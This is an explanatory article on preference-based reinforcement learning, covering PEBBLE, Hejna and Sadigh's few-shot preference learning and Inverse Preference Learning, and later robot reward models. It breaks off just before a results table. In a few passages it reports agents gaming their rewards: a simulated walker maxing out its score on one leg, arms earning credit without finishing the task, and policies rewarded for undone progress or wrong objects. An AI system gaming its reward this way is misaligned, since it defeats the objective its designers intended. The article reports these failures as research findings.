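# Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot preference learning and Inverse Preference Learning

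## How agents learn from comparisons, and why it takes so many

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from judgments about which of two behaviors is better, with no reward function given in advance. On hard tasks, the standard procedure needs more of these judgments than any person would be willing to give. Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh changed that procedure in two ways. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) trained a model of people's preferences on earlier tasks, so that a new task would need fewer answers from a person. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) used no such model and fitted the agent's own estimates of long-run value directly to the comparisons.

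### Rewards and values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent is in some state $s$ (for a robot arm, roughly the positions of the arm and nearby objects) and takes an action $a$. It then receives a numerical reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$ of present and future rewards. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

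Someone has to write the reward $r$, which is hard. Hejna and Sadigh's example is a robot that has to open a door. The simplest design gives a reward only once the door is open, but an arm that moves at random will hardly ever open a door, so it gets almost nothing to learn from. The alternative is to give partial credit, for example for coming close to the handle and for the angle of the door. The designer then has to combine several objectives into one number, and the agent may find a way to get the credit without opening the door. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reports a similar failure. A simulated two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. When it was trained on 200 comparisons from a person instead, it learned to walk on both.

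Two more quantities come up throughout. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ after that, so $V^\pi(s)$ is just the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions the policy might take. The Bellman equation ties them to the reward:

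$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]$$

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the reward is 1, the next state is worth 50 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the action is worth 50.5. Given $r$, an algorithm can start from any guess at $Q^\pi$, use it to compute this sum for every state and action, take the results as its new guess, and repeat until the values stop changing.

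### From answers to a reward model

In preference-based learning, a person is shown two segments, short stretches of the agent's behavior recorded as successive states and actions, and says which is better. Each request for a comparison is called a query, and the answer is called a label. People find comparing two segments much easier than giving a single segment a numerical score.

A reward model then has to make sense of the labels. This is a neural network $\hat r_\psi$, with weights $\psi$, that scores each state and action. The scores add up to a total for each segment, and the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the two totals into the probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2:

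$$P[\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

If the totals are 3 and 2, the probability is $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or about 20.1 divided by 27.5, which is 0.73. Totals of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. The formula gives 0.5 when the totals are equal and more than 0.99 when they differ by 5. It therefore allows for human error, which is most likely when the two segments are almost equally good.

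Training adjusts $\psi$ to make the labels that people actually gave as probable as possible. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of labeled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y \log P[\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2] + (1-y)\log\left(1 - P[\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2]\right)\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person preferred segment 1 and 0 otherwise. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the segment with total 3, and 1.31 if they chose the other one. Each training step raises the preferred segment's total relative to the other's. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected segment, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

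This makes it fairly clear why agents need thousands of answers. A label covers a whole segment and doesn't identify which moment in it was good or bad. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a Stanford thesis that Sadigh supervised, Bıyık (2022) notes that someone who demonstrates a task reveals a choice at every time step, while someone who compares two clips reveals only one. That choice provides at most one bit of information. The reward network in Lee and colleagues' experiments had three layers of 256 units, with more than a hundred thousand weights in total.

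### The PEBBLE loop

In 2022, Hejna and Sadigh mainly compared their method with PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel developed at Berkeley. PEBBLE trains the reward model and the policy at the same time. Before asking a teacher to compare any clips, the agent explores for 10,000 steps, with a stand-in reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. An untrained agent moves aimlessly, which would give the teacher little basis for preferring one clip to another. After this exploration, the method repeats the following steps.

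1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores every transition (state, action, next state) in a memory, the replay buffer.
2. Every few thousand steps, the algorithm draws candidate pairs of segments and picks some to ask about. One way to pick is by disagreement: PEBBLE keeps an ensemble of three reward models, and the algorithm selects the pairs on which their predictions differ most.
3. The teacher labels those pairs.
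4. The algorithm retrains the reward models on all the labels so far, using the loss above.
5. It goes back through the whole replay buffer and replaces every stored reward with the score from the updated model.
6. It updates the policy with Soft Actor-Critic, and the agent goes back to acting.

For step 2, Hejna and Sadigh chose pairs on which the models disagreed. Lee and colleagues tested this rule too, but by default they chose pairs whose predicted probability was closest to one half. If all three models put a pair at exactly 50%, it is a top choice under the default rule but useless under the disagreement rule, because the models agree.

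Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a 2018 algorithm, trains two kinds of network. The critic estimates the Q-function by shrinking the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, that is, by minimizing

$$\left(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s')\right)^2, \qquad \bar V(s') = \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\right]$$

The actor is the policy, and training shifts it toward actions to which the critic gives high values. The $\alpha$ term is a bonus for staying somewhat random, which keeps the agent exploring. SAC is also off-policy, so it can learn from behavior that older versions of the policy produced, which saves many trials. But the reward model keeps changing, so the buffer fills up with scores from outdated versions of it. An influential 2017 method by Paul Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh behavior, but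 they need many more trials. PEBBLE addresses it by relabeling (step 5). When Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately on a simulated four-legged robot, with 1,400 queries, relabeling improved the result significantly and the initial exploration improved it further.

All of this is online learning. The agent keeps producing new behavior and the queries are drawn from it, so a teacher can correct what the agent is doing now. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded behavior, with labels for some pairs of segments, and it cannot run new trials to learn about parts of the task the recordings leave out. The usual offline procedure first fits a reward model to the labels, then runs a reinforcement learning algorithm on the recordings, using the model to supply the rewards. Few-shot preference learning is online, and Inverse Preference Learning is offline.

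### Fifty thousand queries

Much of the evidence on how many answers this takes comes from Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, such as opening a drawer, closing a window or pressing a button. *Meta-World* (2019) describes tasks meant to be diverse but similar enough for a skill to carry over from one to another. Atari games, which earlier research of this kind used, differ so much in looks, controls and goals that training on several at once had often made agents worse. Each Meta-World task comes in many versions, with the object or the goal in a different place. ML10, one standard way to use the set, has ten tasks for training and five unseen ones for testing, according to *Meta-World+* (2025). The score is the share of attempts that succeed.

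A program, rather than a person, answers nearly all the queries in these experiments. Every Meta-World task has a known reward function, so the program can add up the true reward over each segment and label the one with the larger total as preferred. The agent receives only these artificial labels, never the reward itself. This is fast, and it lets researchers check the finished policy against the true objective. But the published query counts are for a labeler that doesn't get bored and can distinguish two clips that look the same to a person.

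Even with a teacher like that, the experiments used many queries. PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on all six Meta-World tasks that Lee and colleagues tried. Their budgets went up to 10,000 queries on four of the tasks, and were 25,000 on Sweep Into and 50,000 on Drawer Open. The experimenters chose these budgets, so fewer queries might also have worked. But at five seconds each, 50,000 answers would take almost seventy hours for one task. Hejna and Sadigh take 50,000 queries as the upper end of what earlier methods had needed, and conclude that no real person could answer that many.

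Some behaviors take fewer queries. Lee and colleagues, acting as the teachers themselves, trained a simulated one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50 queries and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, in no more than an hour of human time. Manipulation tasks seem to be harder partly because they come in stages. Hejna and Sadigh point out that a teacher can't give useful feedback on where a robot arm should put a block until the arm has learned to pick the block up.

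### Asking better questions

Sadigh had earlier taken a different approach to this problem. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) kept the reward model very simple and concentrated on choosing the queries, using a simulated car as their test case. The reward for a trajectory $\xi$ (a whole stretch of driving) was linear, $R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ is a list of hand-made features and $w$ is a list of weights for how much each one matters. The system had to learn five weights, one for each feature listed in Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), which includes this work: distance from the edges of the road, keeping to a lane, speed, heading, and distance from the other car.

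Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant changes no preference, so the search can stay inside a ball of radius 1. If a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, then $w \cdot (\Phi(\xi_A) - \Phi(\xi_B))$ should be positive, a condition that divides the ball in two along a plane. People make mistakes, so the algorithm makes the weights that violate this condition less probable instead of ruling them out. It then constructs the next pair of trajectories so that even the less informative of the two possible answers will remove as much of the remaining volume as possible. A perfect query would halve that volume, so ten perfect queries with perfect answers would leave about a thousandth of it.

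In simulation, this method recovered the true weights significantly better than asking about random scenarios, and better than picking queries from a ready-made list. In a study with people, ten answers from each person were enough to adjust a set of starting weights, and participants preferred the resulting driving to driving from altered weights. Most participants ended up with nearly the same weights, which Sadigh attributed to the limits of the features and the simulator.

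Generating good queries is slow. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measured 79 seconds per query for the driving task and about three minutes for a simulated swimmer. Choosing queries ten at a time cut this to four to six seconds per query. Ten users then answered 150 queries on each of two tasks, and around 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving.

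The counts of 70 and 50,000 comparisons come from different problems. Bıyık and Sadigh were estimating four weights on features they had designed by hand, and they left learning the features to future work. In 2022, Hejna and Sadigh argued that such reward models are too limited for realistic robot tasks, where good behavior may not be a weighted sum of anything a designer thought to measure. Picking the features is also a large part of writing a reward by hand, so a linear model keeps some of that difficulty. The objection fits linear models best. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh, Kochenderfer and Sadigh, 2020), from Sadigh's own group, replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a more flexible statistical model that can take on many shapes. Hejna and Sadigh consider that too restrictive as well.

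They also doubt that clever selection needs many fewer comparisons in practice than asking at random. The evidence is mixed. The two studies they cite are not about robot rewards, and active selection clearly beat random selection in the 2017 driving experiments. The advantage is less consistent with neural reward models. Lee and colleagues found that choosing uncertain pairs helped on the four-legged robot and the harder Meta-World tasks, but made little difference on the easier ones. Hejna and Sadigh similarly found that choosing pairs by disagreement beat random choice on Drawer Open but gave no gain on some other tasks. They kept the neural network and the disagreement queries anyway, and looked for the missing information in tasks the robot had already learned.

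## Few-shot preference learning: pre-training the reward model on earlier tasks

A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers has already produced a lot of data on reaching, gripping and pulling, much of it relevant to opening a door. Few-shot preference learning trains the reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks like these, then adjusts it to a new task with a small number of labels. Hejna and Sadigh assume that all the tasks have the same states, actions and discount factor, but differ in their rewards and, in some cases, in how objects respond to the arm.

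Other researchers had adapted the policy, using agents that adjust to a new task after a few trial runs. Hejna and Sadigh adapted the reward model instead because they expected policy adaptation to need more queries. Fitting a reward model to labels is supervised learning, which is much easier than reinforcement learning.

### Comparisons from earlier tasks

For the Meta-World experiments, Hejna and Sadigh took ten earlier tasks in 25 variations each, with the objects and goals in different places, which gave them 250 reward functions. For each one, they recorded the robot under the benchmark's ready-made policies, with random noise added to the actions. Fifteen episodes used the right policy for that variation, 25 used policies for other variations of the same task, ten used the policy for a different task, and two consisted of random actions. The recordings therefore contained successes,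 near misses and behavior unrelated to the task.

From each set they drew 6,000 pairs of 25-step segments at random. A program then labeled every pair from the known reward.

### Starting weights that adapt quickly

A single reward model trained on all these comparisons at once would learn a compromise between the tasks. The state doesn't include the goal's position, so the same movement can be right in one variation and wrong in another.

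Hejna and Sadigh instead used Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). MAML trains a model's starting weights so that a few gradient steps on a new task give good results. The weights don't have to perform well on any task before those steps.

Each round of training has an inner and an outer update. In the inner update, the algorithm starts from the current weights $\psi$ and takes a trial step on the comparisons $\mathcal{D}_i$ from each earlier task $i$, using the preference loss $\mathcal{L}$ from the Bradley-Terry model:

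$$\psi'_i = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_i)$$

In the outer update, it measures the loss after these trial steps and changes the starting weights to reduce it:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(\psi'_i, \mathcal{D}_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the sizes of the two steps, and $N$ is the number of earlier tasks. The algorithm then discards the adapted weights $\psi'_i$ and keeps the new $\psi$. Since $\psi'_i$ depends on $\psi$ through a gradient, the outer update requires a gradient of a gradient, so it takes more computation than normal training.

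A toy example shows how MAML differs from training on all tasks at once. Suppose the model has a single weight, task A has the loss $4.5\psi^2$, task B has the loss $0.5(\psi-10)^2$, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. One gradient step covers 90% of the distance to A's best value, which is 0, but only 10% of the distance to B's, which is 10. Minimizing the sum of the losses gives $\psi = 1$, where the sum is 45 before adaptation and about 33 after one step on each task separately. MAML gives $\psi = 9$, where the sum is 365 before adaptation but only about 4 after it. MAML starts near B's best value because a single step covers most of the distance to A's.

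Finn and colleagues use separate data for the two updates, so that the starting weights have to help with examples the trial step didn't use. Hejna and Sadigh write the same $\mathcal{D}_i$ for both updates, but in their settings each update uses its own batch of 32 comparisons, with four tasks at a time. They also learn the inner step size during training.

### Adapting to the new task

On the new task, the agent trains online, much as in PEBBLE. There is no initial exploration phase, because Hejna and Sadigh found that it offered little on robot tasks, where the arm has to reach an object and then do something with it. The algorithm repeats these steps:

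1. The agent acts and stores its transitions. In the Meta-World tests, every 5,000 steps the algorithm picks 8 to 20 pairs of segments for the teacher to label. It picks the first batch at random and later ones by disagreement among three pre-trained reward models.
2. It adds the new labels to all the earlier labels for this task.
3. It sets the reward models back to their pre-trained weights $\psi$.
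4. From there it takes up to 40 gradient steps on all the labels, and stops once the model predicts 95% of them correctly. If 40 steps aren't enough, it carries on with Adam, a standard optimizer.
5. The policy then trains on the adapted model's scores, as in PEBBLE.

Without step 3, each session would start from weights already fitted to the earlier labels. Those labels describe what the agent did when it was less skilled, and the reward that best fits the data changes as new behavior comes in. MAML also trained $\psi$ to adapt quickly, but did not do the same for the weights reached after several sessions. Returning to $\psi$ means the model is fitted to all the labels, old and new, from the best starting point.

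To test this, Hejna and Sadigh ran a baseline called Init, which loads the pre-trained weights once and then trains them with Adam from session to session, as PEBBLE does. Init generally did better than PEBBLE on Meta-World but worse than the full method. So pre-training helps by itself, and the adaptation procedure helps further. But Init omits both the reset and the MAML steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the reset alone.

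### Results with artificial labels

The main test used six Meta-World tasks that were not among the ten used for pre-training, with five random seeds for each method. The table shows how many artificial labels the few-shot method received and how many PEBBLE received in a follow-up comparison.

| Task | Few-shot | PEBBLE, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 200 | 4,000 |
| Door Close | 200 | 4,000 |
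| Door Unlock | 500 | 10,000 |
| Button Press | 500 | 10,000 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Total | 4,900 | 98,000 |

With these small budgets, the few-shot method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all the tasks. On every task except Button Press, it eventually performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same budgets, but with 20 times as many labels it performed about as well as the few-shot method.

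Hejna and Sadigh describe their budgets as a twentieth of the largest in the original PEBBLE experiments. In the follow-up comparison, where they ran PEBBLE themselves, the factor is exactly 20 on every task.

Even with half as many labels, the method did nearly as well on Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into. For Window Close, 100 labels were about enough. Choosing queries by disagreement probably explains little of why the method needed so few labels, since it beat random choice on only some of the tasks.

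The reduction in queries was even larger in a running test. A simulated cheetah had to run at 1.5 meters per second, after the reward model had been pre-trained on ten other target speeds between 0.25 and 2.75. The few-shot method converged after about 100 queries, while PEBBLE still performed far worse after 1,000. This was a fairly easy test of transfer, since the new speed lay between speeds used in pre-training. The adaptation procedure also mattered less here, as Init did about as well, with slightly worse final results on two of the three query schedules.

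Hejna and Sadigh also used the cheetah to compare few-shot preference learning with a method that learns from examples of success instead of preferences. Given 200 example states from an expert policy, that method learned more slowly than few-shot preference learning with 200 queries, and its final performance was worse. It failed completely when the examples were random states with only the speed changed to the target. Someone who can easily name a target speed would still find it hard to specify the position of each joint at that speed.

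### Counting all the labels

The factor of 20 covers only the labels on new tasks. Pre-training used 10 tasks × 25 variations × 6,000 comparisons, or 1.5 million artificial labels. Compared with PEBBLE at its larger budgets, the method saved 98,000 − 4,900 = 93,100 labels across the six new tasks. Hejna and Sadigh give neither total, but both follow from their settings. If every label counted equally, the robot would have to learn almost a hundred new tasks before the labels saved matched those used in pre-training. At five seconds per answer, a person would need about 2,080 hours for the 1.5 million comparisons, or a year of forty-hour weeks.

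In these experiments, pre-training took no human time, because the rewards for the earlier tasks were known and a program could compute every label. The method therefore saves human time for someone who has already written rewards for a set of tasks and wants to teach the next one by comparison. Far fewer than 1.5 million pre-training labels might also be enough, but Hejna and Sadigh varied only the number of labels on the new task, not the amount of pre-training data.

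Hejna and Sadigh suggest two options for cases where the earlier rewards are unknown, though they tried neither. If policies for the earlier tasks exist, inverse reinforcement learning could recover a reward from their behavior. Alternatively, the comparisons for task $i$ could label behavior from that task's policy as better than behavior from any other policy. The second option takes very little work, but it can't rank two segments from the same policy, so the reward model would learn little about the difference between a good attempt and a clumsy one.

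Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, pre-trained the reward model without any comparisons. They collected 50,000 transitions from an agent acting at random, labeled them all with the lowest possible reward, and trained the model on them. Most of these labels are wrong, but only slightly, because random behavior is so poor. They added this step to PEBBLE and three related algorithms in nine simulated environments. It significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and never significantly hurt it. Pre-training on poor attempts at a related task also worked, for example attempts to open a drawer when the new task was to open a door. However, this data only shows the model bad behavior, while Hejna and Sadigh's comparisons also contain information about success. Muslimani and Taylor did not test the two methods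 against each other.

### On a real arm

Hejna and Sadigh also tried the method on a Franka Panda, a robot arm common in research labs. In one task the arm had to reach a point, and in the other it had to push a block to one. The policy got no information about where the goal was except through the learned reward. Both pre-training and policy training took place in simulation with artificial labels, and the finished policies then ran on the real arm. The budget was 200 queries for reaching and 2,000 for pushing. This table gives the average final distance from the goal, in centimeters, and its spread:

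| Task | Few-shot | PEBBLE | Counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 ± 4.1 | 10.5 ± 5.6 | within 2.5 |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.9 ± 6.7 | within 2.5 |
| Push, first goal | 18.8 ± 17.5 | 28.0 ± 6.5 | within 5 |
| Push, second goal | 5.6 ± 3.5 | 17.3 ± 9.7 | within 5 |

The few-shot method came closer to the goal than PEBBLE every time, but its average error was always above Hejna and Sadigh's own threshold for success. On the first pushing goal, the block stopped almost 19 centimeters away on average, nearly four times its width. The second pushing goal was easier for both methods, probably because the cameras located the block more accurately on that side of the table. Each reaching goal was run with only four seeds, and each pushing goal with two. These results support ranking the few-shot method above PEBBLE, but they don't show that it can make a robot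 do these tasks reliably.

Hejna and Sadigh add that human comparisons could reduce the need for sensors on a real robot, since nobody has to measure the reward. That sounds plausible, but the arm experiment didn't test it, because the simulator supplied all the labels.

### When the new task is different

If a new task is very unlike the earlier ones, Hejna and Sadigh expect training a reward model from scratch to work better than adapting the pre-trained one. They didn't measure how different a task has to be for that to happen. All their new tasks used the same robot body as the earlier ones, and only the target speed changed for the cheetah and only the goal position for the Franka arm.

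The data format limits reuse more strictly, because the reward model takes the state and action as a list of numbers, and each number has to mean the same thing in every task. The model can't be reused on a robot with different joints, or in a kitchen where nobody has measured the positions of the objects.

### Reward models in 2026

Later reward models avoided this problem by using video and a written instruction. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from rewards learned from demonstrations to large vision-language models, which take in images and text and estimate how far along a task is. Such a model can score a new task without new comparisons because it uses the instruction instead.

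In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two of these models on 45,072 examples from real robots to grade a finished attempt from 1 to 5. Most recordings of robots show successes, so the researchers had to create failures. They kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, and changed the instruction to "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short. When they left out these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

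They then used the larger model's grades to improve an existing policy on a real arm, for two tasks the model had not been trained on. For comparison, they ran the same training with a person judging whether each attempt succeeded. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (Google) | 10% | 45% |
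| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward came close to the person's result on the drawer, but there was still a wide gap on the monkey.

Later in 2026, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues) brought comparisons back into the training. The researchers trained their model on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. On successful demonstrations, the model learns to predict progress frame by frame. That doesn't work for failed attempts, because progress may rise and fall and nobody has recorded how much. For those, the model gets two videos and learns to predict which one better fits the instruction. The training program creates these pairs without human labels by matching a success with a failure, a video of the right task with one of a different task, or a normal video with one in which part of the action runs backward.

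Training on comparisons improved how well the model's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new recordings. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. On a real arm, a policy trained with Robometer's rewards improved from 20% to 85% success in at most 45 minutes, while one trained with rewards from the smaller RoboReward model reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

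Robometer also adapts well to new data. Fine-tuning on about 11,000 trajectories of robot failures and corrections raised its ranking score on such data from 0.44 to about 0.8, while the general vision-language model it was built on reached only about 0.1 after the same fine-tuning. Hejna and Sadigh found something similar on a much smaller scale, but this doesn't show that Robometer descends from their method. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as one of nine works that train domain-specific reward models from human preferences, and contrast their own approach with those works.

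These models are better at scoring a finished attempt than at tracking progress during one. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 systems on 1,117 videos of real robots. When they ranked the videos by the final scores from Robometer or RoboReward, the top tenth contained about twice as many completed tasks as a random selection would. But no system reliably detected when a robot undid some of its progress, for example by dropping an object. The smaller RoboReward model detected about 4% of such moments and Robometer about 26%. None of the systems could report that the camera view didn't show enough to judge. Failing to detect lost progress is a weakness for reinforcement learning with a reward at every step, because a policy can be rewarded for progress it has just undone.

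Instructions also introduce an error that comparisons don't have, because the score can depend on the wording. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave models the same robot video with several versions of the same instruction. When the wording switched between describing the action and describing the goal, some general models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the same video as both a failure and a success in more than half of the cases. The two RoboReward models did this in 9% and 11% of cases.

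## Inverse Preference Learning: training without a reward model

The methods described so far train a reward model and then train a policy on its scores. Because many algorithms use two critics, this can take four networks: the reward model, the policy and both critics. Errors in the reward model also carry over to the critics and then to the policy. In Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), Hejna and Sadigh drop the reward model and fit the Q-function directly to the preference labels, working mainly offline.

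### Reading the reward off the Q-function

The Bellman equation normally gives the Q-function from the reward. Rearranged, it gives the reward from the Q-function:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]$$

If an action is worth 10, the next state is worth 8 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the implicit reward must be 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8.

Under a fixed policy, Q-functions and reward functions correspond one to one. The formula above gives exactly one reward function for each Q-function, since $Q$ and the policy determine everything on the right-hand side. Conversely, suppose two Q-functions had the same implicit reward. The gap between them at any state and action would then equal $\gamma$ times the average gap one step later. The largest gap could therefore be at most $\gamma$ times itself, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, it must be zero. The Q-function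 thus contains everything a reward model could provide. Garg and colleagues had used the same relationship in 2021 to learn from expert demonstrations.

IPL replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry loss with the implicit reward, so each training step updates $Q$ instead of a reward model. The algorithm sums the implicit rewards over segments of 16 to 64 timesteps.

### Why fitting the labels isn't enough

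A Q-function can fit every preference label and still be the Q-function of a bad policy, because the implicit reward depends on what the agent does next. IPL therefore has to improve the policy during training. It can do this with the update from any off-policy algorithm that finds the best policy for a known reward.

The labels also don't determine the overall level of the rewards. Adding 1 to every reward changes no preference, because two segments of equal length gain the same amount, but it raises every Q-value by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In the example above, the action would be worth 20 and the next state 18, for an implicit reward of 20 − 16.2 = 3.8. Many reinforcement learning algorithms raise the Q-function until it reaches its maximum, but there may be no maximum if the implicit rewards can rise too.

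Hejna and Sadigh fix the level with a penalty on the squared implicit rewards, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength:

$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(Q) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_Q(s,a)^2\right]$$

If two one-step segments have implicit rewards of 2.8 and 1.8, the squares add up to 11.08. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 predict the same preference, but their squares add up to only 0.5, so the loss is lower. The penalty also pulls the implicit reward toward zero wherever fitting the labels doesn't require another value.

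### The training loop

The main experiments used a version of IPL built on Implicit Q-Learning, an offline algorithm by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine. An offline agent can easily overrate actions that aren't in the recordings. Implicit Q-Learning avoids this by estimating a state's value from recorded actions only, giving more weight to the better ones. It weights an error by 0.7 if the action is worth more than the current estimate and by 0.3 if it is worth less. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and the other half 10, the estimate settles at 7, while a plain average would be 5.

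IPL repeats these steps:

1. The algorithm draws a batch of labeled pairs and a batch of unlabeled transitions.
2. It updates $Q$ to reduce the preference loss on the labeled pairs and the penalty on both batches.
3. It updates $V$ with the lopsided weights just described.
4. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted by $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$. At $\beta = 3$, an action worth 1 more than the state's estimated value counts about 20 times as much as an action worth exactly that value.

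Ordinary Implicit Q-Learning differs mainly in step 2, where it fits $Q$ to known rewards.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Let $r^*$ be the reward function that minimizes the preference loss plus the penalty. Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL converges to the best policy for $r^*$ if $r^*$ is unique and the underlying algorithm always finds the best policy for a given reward. In the proof, each round of the algorithm fits $Q$ until its implicit reward equals $r^*$, then improves the policy. The next round arrives at the same $r^*$ under a better policy, so the Q-values never fall, and they rise until they reach the optimum.

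The proof is for the tabular case, where every state and action has its own entry in a table, and the penalty has to cover all of them. A robot arm's states are continuous, so in practice IPL uses neural networks. It also penalizes only the states and actions in the recordings, and makes a small update to $Q$ each round instead of fitting it completely. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a real training run will converge.

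It also gives no reason to expect that IPL needs fewer labels, because a reward model trained on the same labels with the same loss and penalty would arrive at the same $r^*$.

### Results with human labels

The main test used eight datasets that Kim and colleagues had collected for Preference Transformer (2023), each with 100 or 500 human labels. That method's reward model is a transformer, a network that processes a whole segment at once, so it can account for earlier events and weight some moments more than others. The reward model in the table is Hejna and Sadigh's own baseline, a plain network that scores one state and action at a time. Higher scores are better, and each is an average over several training runs (five for IPL and the baseline).

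| Dataset | Preference Transformer | Reward model | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, practice data | 84.5 | 70.2 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, with expert data | 69.0 | 103.0 | 74.5 |
| Walker, practice data | 71.3 | 68.8 | 59.9 |
| Walker, with expert data | 110.1 | 109.1 | 108.5 |
| Lift a cube, skilled operators | 91.8 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| Lift a cube, mixed operators | 86.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| Move a can, skilled operators | 69.7 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
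| Move a can, mixed operators | 50.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Average | 79.2 | 83.7 | 79.2 |

IPL beat Preference Transformer's reported scores on five of the eight datasets, with less than a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable weights in the networks). On average across all eight, the two methods did equally well.

The comparison with the plain reward model is less favorable for IPL. Hejna and Sadigh describe IPL as the same or better on six datasets, but its average was higher on only two. They count the other four as "the same" because IPL was within 5% of the reward model. Most of the gap in the overall average comes from the hopper with expert data.

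The plain reward model is also a much stronger baseline than Kim and colleagues' results suggested. On the hopper's practice data, their version scored 11.6 and Hejna and Sadigh's scored 70.2, probably because Hejna and Sadigh tuned theirs carefully and trained it on random parts of each segment. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports more stable results from simple reward networks than from transformers.

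Hejna and Sadigh emphasize that IPL's results varied less between training runs. Its standard deviation averaged 4.8 points, compared with 8.2 for their reward model. Almost all of this difference comes from one dataset, the hopper's practice data, where the reward model's standard deviation was 35. Without that dataset, the averages are 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for the reward model.

Without the penalty, IPL did worse on all eight datasets. Its score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on the hopper's practice data and from 57.6 to 13.8 on the can-moving data from mixed operators. Moderate changes to the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, often had little effect.

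Learning can still be unstable within a run because the policy and the implicit reward both change throughout training, whereas a finished reward model stays fixed. Hejna and Sadigh call this a core limitation. IPL often reached its best performance well before the end of training. On the hopper's practice data, it would have beaten Preference Transformer if training had stopped at the right time, but someone working purely offline can't test the policy to find out when to stop.

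### Does IPL need fewer labels?

A second test varied the number of artificial labels on five Meta-World tasks. As in the few-shot experiments, the recordings ranged from noisy expert runs to random movements. Averaging Hejna and Sadigh's results over the five tasks gives these success rates:

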